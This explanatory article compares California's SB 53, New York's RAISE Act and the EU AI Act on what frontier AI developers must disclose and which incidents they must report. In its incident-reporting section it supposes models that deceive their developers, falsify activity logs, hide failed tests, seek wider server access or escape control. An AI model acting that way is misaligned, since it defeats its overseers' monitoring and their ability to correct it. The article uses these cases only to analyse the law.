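# Laws that require frontier AI developers to disclose risks and report incidents

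## Why do these laws make AI developers report on themselves?

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act require companies that build the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, to disclose the dangers they find in those models and to report serious incidents. The European rules came first, California's took effect in January 2026, and New York's follow in January 2027. All three laws rely on companies' statements about their own models. A public authority receives these statements and the public sees some of them, but the tests and logs behind them stay with the company.

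These laws make developers report on themselves because developers have the evidence. A developer trains and tests a model, and often uses it internally before releasing it. If the model gives a tester real help with a biological weapon, or evades the software that monitors it, the company's staff know first, and outsiders learn what the company chooses to tell them. California's Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection points out in its analysis of the bill, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), that the most serious risks may appear well before release. In *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) describe an information deficit between industry and government. As an example of its effects, they note that early drafts of the EU AI Act left out general-purpose models.

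Even California's case for acting relied on what developers had published about their own models. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) argued that the danger had grown since late 2024, and much of its evidence came from these documents. Google had written that Gemini 2.5 Pro crossed an early-warning threshold for help with cyberattacks. Anthropic had added safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model needed them.

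Statements like these are self-reports, which are claims about a model's risks or about an incident by the company that built the model. In an independent check, someone with their own access to the evidence and no stake in the answer verifies the claim. Outside testers do not always provide such a check, because the developer may pay them, decide how long they have access to the model and limit what they can publish. Bommasani and colleagues therefore distinguish contractors from true third parties, who have no commercial tie to the developer.

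### Which companies and which dangers

A frontier model is, loosely, one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its day. The laws define the term more precisely by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. SB 53 sets the threshold at 10^26 operations and counts later fine-tuning as well as the original run. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an archived copy of the statute, gives the full definitions. A company that has trained such a model, or has begun to, is a frontier developer. If it and its affiliates also took in more than $500 million in the previous calendar year, it is a large frontier developer and has more duties. New York uses the same two figures. The EU's default threshold is ten times lower, at 10^25 operations, but regulators there can also consider other factors, such as how many businesses use a model.

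Compute is a practical threshold because a company can estimate it before training starts, whereas it can measure a model's abilities only once the model exists. But compute is a crude measure of risk. Risk rises gradually rather than jumping at a threshold, and Bommasani and colleagues note that the compute needed for a given level of performance has been falling. Developers also calculate their own compute, so whether the law applies to a company depends partly on a self-report. SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend updated definitions by 1 January 2027, and to aim for ones that someone other than the developer can verify.

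The two state laws cover only catastrophic risk. That means a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of the following:

- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
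- carry out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

A fall in a company's share price does not count as damage. The definition also excludes risks from information that a person could find in much the same form without an AI model.

### How the laws came about

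SB 53 was State Senator Scott Wiener's second attempt. The first, SB 1047, passed the legislature in 2024 and went much further. It would have required developers to adopt safety protocols before training a model, keep the ability to shut it down, and withhold it if it posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. A new state board would have issued guidance and set auditing standards. *SB 1047* would also have required each developer to hire a third-party auditor every year from January 2026.

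Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024), he objected that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could "give the public a false sense of security", because smaller specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also faulted the bill for ignoring whether a system was used in a high-risk setting. He accepted that the state could not wait for a catastrophe, but he wanted rules based on evidence about where AI capabilities were heading. His objection about size also applies to the law he signed a year later, which uses the same 10^26 threshold and adds a revenue test. The two bills differ mainly in what they require of companies above the threshold.

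After the veto, Newsom asked the academics and policy experts Fei-Fei Li, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Jennifer Tour Chayes to lead a working group. The group published the California Report on 17 June 2025. The California Report took no position on any particular bill. It became known for the phrase "trust but verify", meaning that policy should draw on what developers know, because they understand their technology better than anyone, and that other people should be able to confirm it.

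Bommasani and colleagues used history to argue for independent verification of what industry claims. Tobacco companies' own research confirmed that smoking was harmful while their public statements stressed doubt, and oil companies did much the same with their climate models. Bommasani and colleagues did not ascribe those motives to AI companies, but they concluded from the tobacco case that "transparency alone is insufficient".

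Senator Scott Wiener rebuilt SB 53 around the report within weeks. In his July 2025 press release, *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, he presented the bill as writing into law the safety commitments that Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had already made voluntarily. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, making California the first state with a statute aimed specifically at frontier AI. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, he described the law as a blueprint for other states.

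New York adopted nearly the same rules in two steps. Its legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December on the understanding that lawmakers would then amend it. She had reportedly threatened to veto the bill or replace its whole text with California's, as MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) recounts. She said the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". The amendments, which Hochul signed on 27 March 2026, brought the act into line with SB 53, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The two laws still differ, because the amending bill, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, creates an office that can write further reporting rules and charges its costs to the large developers.

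The EU AI Act is much broader, and only part of it concerns general-purpose models. That part singles out models with systemic risk, a class defined partly by the 10^25 threshold. The Act's wording on these models is general, so a voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, explains how companies can show they comply. Companies that sign the Code send a confidential risk file, the Model Report, to the AI Office, the European Commission body that supervises them.

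| Law | Applies from | Companies covered | Who receives reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Providers of models with systemic risk, presumed above 10^25 training operations | AI Office |
| California SB 53 | 1 January 2026 | Frontier developers (above 10^26 operations), with fuller duties above $500 million in annual revenue | Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) |
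| New York RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Same thresholds as California, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York | New office in the Department of Financial Services |

### The case for disclosure

Lawmakers could have taken stronger measures, such as licensing developers or requiring official approval before each release. The argument against doing so yet starts from the "evidence dilemma" described in the International AI Safety Report, an expert assessment led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Lawmakers who act early, on limited evidence, may write useless or unnecessary rules, but if they wait for strong evidence, the harm may happen first.

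*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a guide to putting SB 53 into practice, describes the law as a way to generate evidence for later policy. Companies design their own methods of managing risk and disclose the reasoning behind them, so the state avoids setting technical rules that the next generation of models might make obsolete. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection called this a "very light-touch approach" because the bill sets no particular standard and only makes developers explain whether and how they deal with catastrophic risks. On that reading, a company with weak precautions could comply by describing them accurately.

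Bommasani and colleagues also argue that sharing this information costs companies fairly little, since they already produce much of it for their own use. They expected publicity to change behaviour, because a careless company stands out when outsiders can compare developers' precautions. But they made that prediction about verified disclosures. It is weaker without verification, because a developer that writes well about its precautions could look safer than one that takes better precautions.

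The argument for compulsory disclosure was that voluntary disclosure was patchy. The legislature found that the major developers had already published safety frameworks, but that not all developers were reporting in a way that was "consistent and sufficient" to protect the public. The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scored 14 developers on their openness, supports that finding. Developers scored an average of 47% for sharing information about risks and 31% for sharing information about how they mitigate those risks.

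American free-speech law may limit what a state can make developers disclose. Bommasani and colleagues report that courts are more likely to uphold a disclosure duty when the information is factual and uncontroversial than when it is highly subjective. A test score fits the first description better than a company's judgment that its model is safe enough to release, though that judgment is often what readers most want to know.

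### What lawmakers dropped

Much of what disappeared between the early drafts and the final laws belonged to the "verify" half of the phrase. SB 1047 would have required yearly audits, but it was vetoed. In July 2025, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection added a milder requirement to SB 53, under which third parties would audit each year whether developers followed their own safety protocols. The committee set the start at 2030 because the AI auditing industry was too young to meet the demand sooner. The requirement was removed by September, and in a later analysis the committee attributed this and other cuts to the opposition's concerns. The same round of amendments lowered the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million. It also dropped public disclosure of developers' assessments of the risks from their internal use of models, requiring only confidential summaries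 for Cal OES.

In New York, Assemblymember Alex Bores, the RAISE Act's sponsor, listed third-party review of safety plans among four things that AI companies needed to do, but an early amendment removed the review requirement. Governor Hochul's changes later removed a ban on releasing any model that its developer had found to create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and cut the maximum fines by 90%.

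A shortage of qualified auditors is a fair reason to delay audits, but it does not explain why California also deleted the date. According to the California Report's chapter on the internet, early design choices tend to persist, and security flaws from the network's first years outlasted the small, trusting community it was built for. A reporting system that starts without an independent check could prove just as hard to change. Both state laws require large developers to disclose how much outside evaluators were involved in assessing a model, but neither requires an audit. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues support the approach but write that California will need to strengthen its system for evaluating models.

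If these laws are meant to gather evidence, their value depends on how credible developers' reports are. Suppose a developer reports that its new model could help a novice build a weapon. Under a voluntary system, it might have said so to look responsible or to advertise how powerful the model was. A legal duty to report, with a penalty for false statements, could make the same warning more credible, but it could add little if nobody can check whether the warning is true.

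When reporting was optional, outsiders could learn very little from a developer's silence. Under a duty to report, silence may mean that nothing happened, but it may also mean that the company did not look, judged the event to fall outside the legal definition, or broke the law. Bommasani and colleagues cite evidence of low compliance with mandatory reporting in other fields, such as the reporting of bad reactions to vaccines. The central questions are therefore whether people should believe a compelled warning more than a voluntary one, and whether a developer's silence should reassure them more now than it did before.

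## What must a developer disclose about its models' risks?

A developer must make some disclosures even when no incident has occurred. In California and New York, a large frontier developer must publish a document on how it handles catastrophic risk and a report on each model it releases. It must also send the state confidential summaries of the risks from using its models internally. In the EU, a company that follows the Code of Practice sends much more evidence to the AI Office but may publish much less. All of these rules specify which documents a company must write and which subjects it must cover, but they largely let the company decide how much risk is acceptable.

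### California's frontier AI framework

The main standing document under SB 53 is the frontier AI framework, in which a large frontier developer describes how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk. The company must publish it on its own website. The statute, which AGORA reproduces, lists ten subjects:

- how the company uses national standards, international standards and industry best practice;
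- the thresholds it uses to judge whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk;
- the safeguards it applies in response to those assessments;
- how it reviews assessments and safeguards before it releases a model or uses it extensively inside the company;
- how it uses third parties to assess risks and safeguards;
- when it updates the framework, and when it counts a model as modified enough to need a new report;
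- how it protects the weights of unreleased models (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft and tampering;
- how it identifies and responds to critical safety incidents;
- the internal governance that keeps staff to these processes;
- how it assesses and manages risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight.

The law requires a company to describe how it "approaches" each of ten subjects, but it sets no minimum for any of them. For example, a company could describe its approach to third-party assessment by writing only that it consults outside experts when it sees a need. An earlier, stricter draft, included in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025), would have required developers to describe their testing procedures "in specific detail", a phrase the final law omits.

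A large developer must implement and comply with its own framework. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, points out in its comparison of the laws that the state can fine a company for breaking its framework. Voluntary frameworks carried no such penalty. But the risk of a fine also gives cautious companies a reason to promise little. If a company commits to withholding any model that scores above a stated level on a stated test, a court can tell whether it kept its word, but it is much harder to show that a company broke a promise of "appropriate safeguards".

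Each large developer must review its framework at least once a year and update it "as appropriate". If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, but it doesn't need anyone's approval. Under this wording, a company could relax a threshold, release a model under the relaxed version, and publish its explanation up to 30 days after making the change. Outsiders could then compare the two versions.

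### Transparency reports

A frontier developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. Deploying a model means making it available to a third party. This excludes internal use and access given to outsiders mainly so that they can help develop or evaluate the model.

The basic report contains seven items:

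- the developer's website;
- a way for people to contact the company;
- the release date;
- the languages the model supports;
- the kinds of output it produces, such as text or images;
- its intended uses;
- any general restrictions on use.

None of these items concerns catastrophic risk, so a frontier developer below the revenue threshold can release a model without publishing any assessment of its dangers.

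A large frontier developer must add summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, the extent to which third-party evaluators took part, and any other steps taken to follow its framework for that model. It may put all this in a system card or model card, the technical document AI companies already tend to publish with a new model. The law requires only summaries, so readers get the company's account of a test without the transcripts or scoring behind it.

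A company summarises the assessments it conducted under its own framework, so the framework determines how much there is to report. METR examines a matching clause in Illinois's SB 315, a third state law on the California model that adds yearly outside audits from 2028. It reads the duty to disclose the assessments a framework calls for, and their outcomes, as implying a duty to carry them out. But the company chooses which tests its framework calls for and how demanding they are. It also sets the criteria for a "substantially modified" model, which gives it some say over when it must produce a new report.

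### Risks from internal use

A model with weak safeguards could do damage while a company's own staff use it to write code or run research, before the public has any access. SB 53 therefore requires large developers to send Cal OES a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use, by default every three months. A developer can choose another reasonable schedule by telling Cal OES in writing, and the statute does not require the agency's consent.

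Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* describes a portal where developers submit the summaries. Companies and members of the public can also use it to report incidents. The law exempts the summaries from California's public records act and limits access within the agency to staff with a specific need to know. From 2027, Cal OES will produce a yearly report with anonymised information about critical safety incidents, but the statute does not require it to include anything from the internal-use summaries. The public could therefore remain unaware of what the summaries contain and how many companies submit them.

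Taken alone, the clause on "any assessment" covers existing assessments but does not require a company to make one every quarter. The framework partly fills this gap, because the company must describe in it how it assesses risk from internal use, and must then do what it described. A company that commits in its framework to assessing each new internal model will have something to summarise. If it commits to an assessment only when it sees signs of danger, a thin summary may mean that it assessed the risk and found little, or that it made no assessment.

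### Redactions and false statements

A developer can remove material from the documents it publishes when necessary to protect trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe what kind of material it removed and justify each redaction, as far as it can without revealing what it is protecting, and keep the full text for five years. Some redactions are plainly sensible, since a detailed account of how a model helped testers plan a biological attack could help an attacker. But the details that are dangerous to publish are often those an expert would need to judge whether a risk assessment was sound, and the developer initially decides what to remove.

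The ban on false statements distinguishes these reports from voluntary ones more than any other rule does. No frontier developer may make a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from its frontier models or about how it manages that risk. For large developers, the ban also covers statements about whether they have implemented and complied with their frameworks. The wording does not limit the ban to the required documents, so it appears to cover blog posts and interviews too. A company could break the rule by exaggerating a danger to advertise its model's power, as well as by playing the danger down.

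The ban has an exception for statements that were both made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances. Suppose a company announces that its model gives no useful help with nerve agents, and later research proves the claim wrong. The exception should protect the company if it had tested the model carefully by the standards of the day, but would not if it had asked the model only three questions, even if it sincerely believed the claim.

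The ban covers statements, so it is harder to apply to silence. It may cover a misleading half-truth, as when a company reports the tests a model passed and leaves out the one it failed. But a company that never tested for a danger has no result to misstate, and it can truthfully write that it has seen no evidence of that danger.

### What New York adds

New York's RAISE Act, as amended in March 2026, copies most of California's disclosure rules almost word for word. The ten framework subjects, the yearly review, the 30-day rule, the contents of the transparency report, the grounds for redaction, and the ban on false statements and its exception all match California's. A company can probably write one set of public documents for both states if they meet New York's slightly higher standard.

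In the text from the New York State Senate, the framework "describes in detail how" a developer "handles" each subject, which is close to the phrase that California dropped. How much detail is enough remains open, though the new office in the Department of Financial Services could settle this by rule. The office could also require companies to send it their frameworks directly.

Developers must send internal-use summaries to the same office, again every three months by default, but here the office must agree to any other schedule. New York also lets the office share the summaries with other government bodies, whereas California's clause on sharing information with the legislature, the governor and federal agencies mentions only incident reports and reports from employees. New York's office therefore has clearer legal authority to share a worrying summary with other officials.

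The act requires a disclosure statement that California's law does not. From 1 January 2027, a large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without a current statement on file. The statement gives the company's names and addresses, its major owners and three people whom officials can contact. A privately held company lists everyone with a stake of 5% or more, including former owners from the past five years, while a publicly traded one lists only holders of 50% or more. The company renews the statement every two years, or sooner if the model changes hands or the information changes materially. The office will publish a list of the companies that have filed. The state can use the statements to identify which companies should be sending it reports, but they do not describe a model's risks.

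### The European documents

The EU's AI Act places duties on the provider, the company that puts a model on the EU market. *Article 53* of the Act, as published by the European Commission, covers all general-purpose models. It requires providers to keep technical documentation on how they trained and tested a model, including evaluation results, and to give it to the AI Office or national authorities on request. Providers must also give information to companies that build products on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Some providers of open-source models are exempt from the documentation duties, unless their models pose systemic risk.

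For those models, the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55* sets out further duties. Providers must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to provoke dangerous behaviour. They must also assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. Article 55 requires action on risk directly, whereas the Californian law relies on whatever the company put in its framework. The call for a risk report before release comes from the Code of Practice, not from Article 55.

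The Code's signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. METR notes that Meta declined to sign, so it must show by other adequate means that it complies with the Act. Georgetown University's CSET says signing appeals to companies because it brings a "presumption of conformity", meaning that regulators assume a company that follows the Code is complying. But Article 55 reserves that phrase for formal European standards, which would eventually replace the Code. It says only that companies may rely on the Code to demonstrate compliance. Signing still spares a company the work of devising and defending its own method.

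Signatories of the Code write a Safety and Security Framework, which resembles the Californian framework but has to cover more. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, a copy of the relevant part of the Code, lists its contents. Every signatory has to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The American laws do not list the last of these. For each risk, the company defines measurable tiers based on what a model can do, including at least one tier that its model has not reached. It explains which safeguards each tier would require and why its criteria keep the risk acceptable. It also estimates when it will build a model that exceeds the highest tier it has reached so far, which the state laws do not require.

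The AI Office gets the unredacted framework within five business days of the company's final internal approval. The company reassesses the framework at least every 12 months, and that assessment has to cover any times the company failed to follow its own rules and explain why.

### The Model Report

The Model Report is the EU's counterpart to the transparency report and is far more demanding. Mainly, the company must justify in detail why the model's systemic risks are acceptable, including the safety margins it allowed for error. It must also state the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. Readers can later compare those conditions with events, so this part of the report is easier to test than a simple assurance of safety.

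The report includes all evaluation results relevant to understanding the systemic risks and explains how the company ran and scored each test. For every relevant evaluation, the company supplies at least five randomly chosen samples of test inputs and the model's outputs, or more if the AI Office asks. These samples help officials see whether a model that "failed" a task had attempted it, refused, or hit a software fault. They are not an independent check, because the company draws them itself from tests it designed.

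The company also describes its safeguards and their limits, the decision to proceed, and how it plans to develop the model over the next six months. Smaller companies may give less detail.

The AI Office receives the Model Report by the time the model goes on the market. If the office considers a company to be acting in good faith, the company may deliver the full report up to 15 business days late, provided it sends an interim version with its reasons for proceeding. California's transparency report can appear on release day. None of these rules requires a waiting period for officials to read a risk report before customers get the model.

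A signatory updates the report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that its justification no longer holds, for instance because the model has gained new tools or a serious incident has occurred. If it changes the model deliberately, it must finish updating the report before putting the changed version on the market. It must also update the reports on its most capable models at least every six months, unless their capabilities and behaviour have not changed, a more capable model will replace them within a month, or they qualify as "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier model.

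The public sees much less than EU officials do. A signatory to the EU code publishes a summary of its framework and Model Reports only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or mitigate systemic risk, and it can remove sensitive commercial information. California's duty to publish doesn't depend on a necessity test. An outsider may therefore learn more about a model's risks from a document published under California law, even though EU officials hold a fuller one.

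Models that a company uses only internally are a difficult case, because the Model Report requirement depends on a model being placed on the market. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that a model can count as placed on the market once its provider builds it into a system and puts that system into service. An exception for purely internal processes does not cover models with systemic risk, so a company that builds such a model into an internal tool in Europe may owe a Model Report before it has any customers. The EU has no direct equivalent of the quarterly summary that the American states require.

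### When outsiders must test the model

Under the state laws, a company that used no outside evaluators can simply say so, but the Code expects qualified independent evaluators to test each model alongside the company's own staff. An independent evaluator must have no financial, operational or management dependence on the signatory and must reach its conclusions free from the signatory's control. The definition does not mention fees, so a paid tester with many other clients could probably qualify.

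Evaluators should get adequate access, information, computing power and time. Under the Code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most tests. Where appropriate, access includes a version of the model with the fewest safeguards, because testing a model that refuses every dangerous request reveals little about what it could do once someone removes the refusals. The company attaches any available evaluators' reports to its Model Report, subject to existing confidentiality duties, and the evaluators still decide whether to publish their findings.

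A company may go without outside evaluators in two situations. One is when the new model is similarly safe to a reference model, or safer. To qualify, the company must foresee no materially different way for the new model to cause harm, the model must score no higher on relevant benchmarks apart from negligible or harmless differences, and the company must know of no other reason to think the risk has grown. The reference model may have been through the full risk process, or it may have been released before the Code appeared in July 2025, in which case it need not have had an outside evaluation. Still, the benchmark condition makes it hard for a company to use this exemption for a model that is clearly more capable than its predecessors.

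The other exception applies when a company searches early, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days, and still cannot appoint a qualified evaluator. It can then proceed without one, but it has to allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. The company first judges for itself whether either exception applies, and the AI Office learns of that judgment from the Model Report, which has to justify it.

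After release, signatories give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable versions of the model, again unless it is similarly safe or safer. They may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and they normally cannot delay publication of the evaluators' findings by more than 30 business days.

### The documents compared

| Document | Author | Reader | Public or confidential | Trigger |
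|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI framework (California, New York) | Large frontier developer | Anyone | Public, with redactions | Standing duty; yearly review; material changes within 30 days |
| Transparency report (California, New York) | Every frontier developer; large ones add risk summaries | Anyone | Public, with redactions | Release of a new or substantially modified model |
| Internal-use summary (California) | Large frontier developer | Cal OES | Confidential | Every three months, or on the developer's own reasonable schedule |
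| Internal-use summary (New York) | Large frontier developer | Office in the Department of Financial Services | Confidential | Every three months, or on a schedule the office accepts |
| Disclosure statement (New York) | Large frontier developer | Same office | The office publishes a list of filers | Before the company develops, deploys or operates a frontier model; every two years |
| Technical documentation (EU, Article 53) | Provider | AI Office and national authorities | Confidential | Request from an authority |
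| Safety and Security Framework (EU Code) | Signatory | AI Office | Confidential; public summary where necessary | Within five business days of final approval or update |
| Model Report (EU Code) | Signatory | AI Office | Confidential; public summary where necessary | Placing a model on the market; later changes; every six months for top models |

### One model from training to release

Suppose that Halden, an invented company with $2 billion in yearly revenue and staff in California and New York, decides in January 2027 to train a model called Tern with more than 10^26 operations. Halden has signed the Code and plans to sell Tern in Europe. It has already published its frontier AI framework and filed its New York disclosure statement. Tern then sets off these filings:

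1. In January, Halden knows that Tern will pass the EU's compute threshold, so it has two weeks to notify the Commission, as the European Commission's *Article 52* requires. It approves its European framework within four weeks of that notice and gives the AI Office access within five business days of approval.
2. In April, Halden's engineers in California and New York start using Tern to write code. Halden sends Cal OES and the New York office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from this use, by default every three months. It owes no transparency report, because it has not deployed Tern.
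3. In June, tests put Tern above Halden's own threshold for dangerous cyber capabilities. The result calls for the safeguards that Halden's framework prescribes, but it does not by itself require a new filing. It may reach the two states in the next quarterly summary if it bears on internal use.
4. In July, Halden decides that its threshold was too cautious and raises it. It has 30 days to publish the revised framework with a justification. It also sends the AI Office its updated European framework, with a log of what changed and why.
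5. In September, Halden releases Tern. By release day it publishes a transparency report that can serve both states, and it gives the AI Office a Model Report that includes the results from outside evaluators. It also publishes the EU's training-data summary and prepares the documentation for companies that will build on Tern.
6. In November, Halden gives Tern new tools that make it materially more capable. It updates the Model Report before the change goes live. It publishes a new transparency report only if Tern now counts as substantially modified under the criteria in Halden's framework.
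7. By May 2028, six months after that update, the AI Office is due another Model Report if Tern is still among Halden's most capable models and no exception applies.

An incident at any point would start separate and much shorter deadlines. If none occurs, Halden can use Tern internally from April to September without telling the public that the model exists. The AI Office knows from the January notice that Halden is training Tern, and the two states know whatever the summaries contain.

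### Who sets the standard

In this example, Halden's most consequential act was to raise its threshold for dangerous cyber capabilities in July. Before the change, Halden would have had to
 state in an honest transparency report that Tern had crossed the threshold, but afterwards it could honestly report that Tern had not, although the model and its test results were the same.

The same problem affects comparisons between companies. Suppose one company sets its biological threshold at any meaningful help to a novice, and another sets it at enabling a novice to carry out the whole process of making a weapon. If they test equally capable models, the first may report a danger and the second none, without either making a false statement. A reader who overlooks the different thresholds would conclude that the first company's model is more dangerous.

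The state laws define catastrophic risk by the scale of the harm, but they do not specify which test results make that harm likely enough to act on. Each company decides this when it chooses its thresholds and tests, and it can revise both. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* observes that the more demanding state proposals on AI have failed, while modest ones that mirror industry practice have become law. This helps explain why the laws rely so heavily on the companies' own methods.

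The Code limits this freedom. A signatory has to make its tiers measurable, use state-of-the-art methods, add a safety margin and defend its reasoning to the AI Office. It may proceed only if the risk is acceptable, but it decides that itself, and the Code sets no figure for acceptable risk that applies to every company. The AI Office does get the signatory's unredacted argument and some of the underlying test data, which readers in the American states mostly lack, and it can question the signatory about them. The European Commission says the office has been doing so since August 2025 in regular "technical compliance dialogues".

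A statement that a model stayed below a company's threshold is therefore informative only to someone who knows where the threshold is, how hard the company tested the model and whether either has changed. The false-statement ban makes it riskier to lie about the result but does not make a lenient threshold unlawful.

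## Which incidents must be reported, and how quickly?

Lawmakers defined the incidents that developers must report, although developers choose their own thresholds for risk. California and New York use the term "critical safety incident", and the EU's AI Act uses "serious incident". With one main exception, an event meets these definitions only after it has caused harm. The developer is the first to decide whether an event qualifies. Fischer and Presta (2026) observe in *AI Goes Off Script* that companies now decide how, when and what to report after an AI system breaks out of its limits.

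### California's four kinds of incident

California's statute, which AGORA reproduces, lists four kinds of event, any one of which must be reported. This requirement applies to every frontier developer, including those too small to have to provide summaries of their risk assessments. It covers only models above the 10^26 threshold, although the law encourages reports about smaller ones.

| Kind of event | Must someone die or suffer injury? | Is behaviour that a test elicits exempt? |
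|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to model weights, or their alteration or removal | Yes | No |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about | No, because property damage above $1 billion is enough | No |
| Loss of control of a model | Yes | No |
| Deception of the developer by the model | No | Yes, if the test was designed to elicit it |

The weights clause applies when a frontier model's weights are accessed, changed or copied out without permission. It doesn't specify by whom, so it appears to cover a spy, an employee or the model itself. But the event counts only if it "results in death or bodily injury". One minor injury is enough, but financial loss alone isn't, even if a theft costs the company billions.

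The statute's whistleblower chapter has a wider version of this clause that also counts property damage. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026), a paper on when to alert other countries, quotes the wider version. That version only helps determine which employees the chapter protects, and the duty to report uses the narrower one.

The catastrophic harm clause covers "harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk". On the most natural reading, the harm must reach the scale that defines a catastrophic risk, which is more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in property damage. An unsupervised cyberattack by a model that caused $900 million in damage would not qualify. Officials would almost certainly know about a disaster large enough to qualify before the report arrived, though they might not know that an AI model had contributed to it. A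 looser reading would include any harm from an event that could have been catastrophic, such as a chemical attack that injured ten people in a crowd of hundreds.

Loss of control counts as a reportable incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. The statute does not define "loss of control", but the term usually means that an AI system acts outside the limits its developer set and the developer cannot stop it at the time. An agent (a model that carries out tasks with software tools) could escape its developer's control and delete a company's databases without meeting this clause. The clause does not exempt tests, so a developer would have to report losing control of a model during a test if someone was hurt as a result.

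The deception clause is the only one that requires no harm at all. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) points out that this clause therefore determines whether a developer must report an event before anyone is hurt. It has several conditions:

- The model must use deceptive techniques against its developer. Deceiving a customer or an outside evaluator is not enough.
- It must do so to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring.
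- It must do so outside an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior".
- The way it does so must demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk".

The exemption for evaluations is sensible because developers build tests to elicit deception, and without the exemption the companies that tested most thoroughly would have the most incidents to report. But its wording is fairly narrow. If a model falsifies its own activity log during a test of its hacking ability, the exemption arguably does not apply, because the developer designed the test to elicit hacking rather than deception. A company could still argue that any realistic hacking test also elicits attempts to avoid detection.

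The condition about increased risk leaves the most to the company's judgment. The statute gives no baseline for measuring an increase and no test for when one is material. A model that conceals a failed software test from an engineer has deceived its developer, but few people would say this materially increases the risk of catastrophe. A model that conceals its efforts to gain wider access to the company's servers is a stronger case. Many real events would probably fall between these two.

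### New York's version

The New York State Senate's text of the amended RAISE Act repeats California's four clauses almost word for word. An earlier version required developers to report a "safety incident", which TechRepublic's *RAISE Act* describes as either a known critical harm or an incident that showed an increased risk of one. Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. That version set a higher casualty threshold than California does, but it might have required developers to report a dangerous event that hurt nobody and involved no deception by the model, which the amended Act does not require.

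New York kept a shorter deadline that also starts earlier. City & State (2025) reports that Governor Hochul had proposed California's 15 days, with a duty to report only once an incident had definitely happened. Legislative leaders negotiated 72 hours and a duty to report when a company reasonably believes an incident has occurred.

### The EU's definition and its awkward fit

The AI Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to certain harms. *AI incident notification in the EU AI Act* quotes the list:

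- a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health;
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of duties under EU law that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

The EU list covers a much broader range of harms than the state laws do. A single death counts even if nobody lost control of the model. Serious property damage counts even if it is well below $1 billion. Unlawful discrimination, which the American definitions don't cover, can count too. But the EU list has no equivalent of the deception clause.

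The definition of a serious incident refers to AI systems, but Article 55 of the Act uses the term for a duty on providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk. The European Commission's *Article 3* describes an AI system as something that infers from its inputs how to produce outputs, such as predictions or decisions. A model is one component of a system. A chatbot, for example, combines a model with an interface, filters and perhaps a search tool. The definition of a serious incident suits the duty in Future of Life Institute's *Article 73*, under which providers of high-risk AI systems report incidents involving their own products.

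The mismatch causes problems in at least three situations. If a thief copies a model's weights, no AI system has obviously malfunctioned. If a model misbehaves during testing, a company could argue that the model is not yet part of a system, although a model connected to tools and given a task is much like one. And if another company builds a product on the model, any harm may occur in a system that the model's provider does not run and cannot observe.

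Official guidance has not settled what counts as a serious incident under the duty on general-purpose models. The European Commission's (2025) draft guidance on the meaning of "serious incident" excluded that duty. *EU AI Act GPAI Model Obligations in Force*, by the law firm Latham & Watkins, lists the criteria for reporting serious incidents among the questions that the Code of Practice leaves open.

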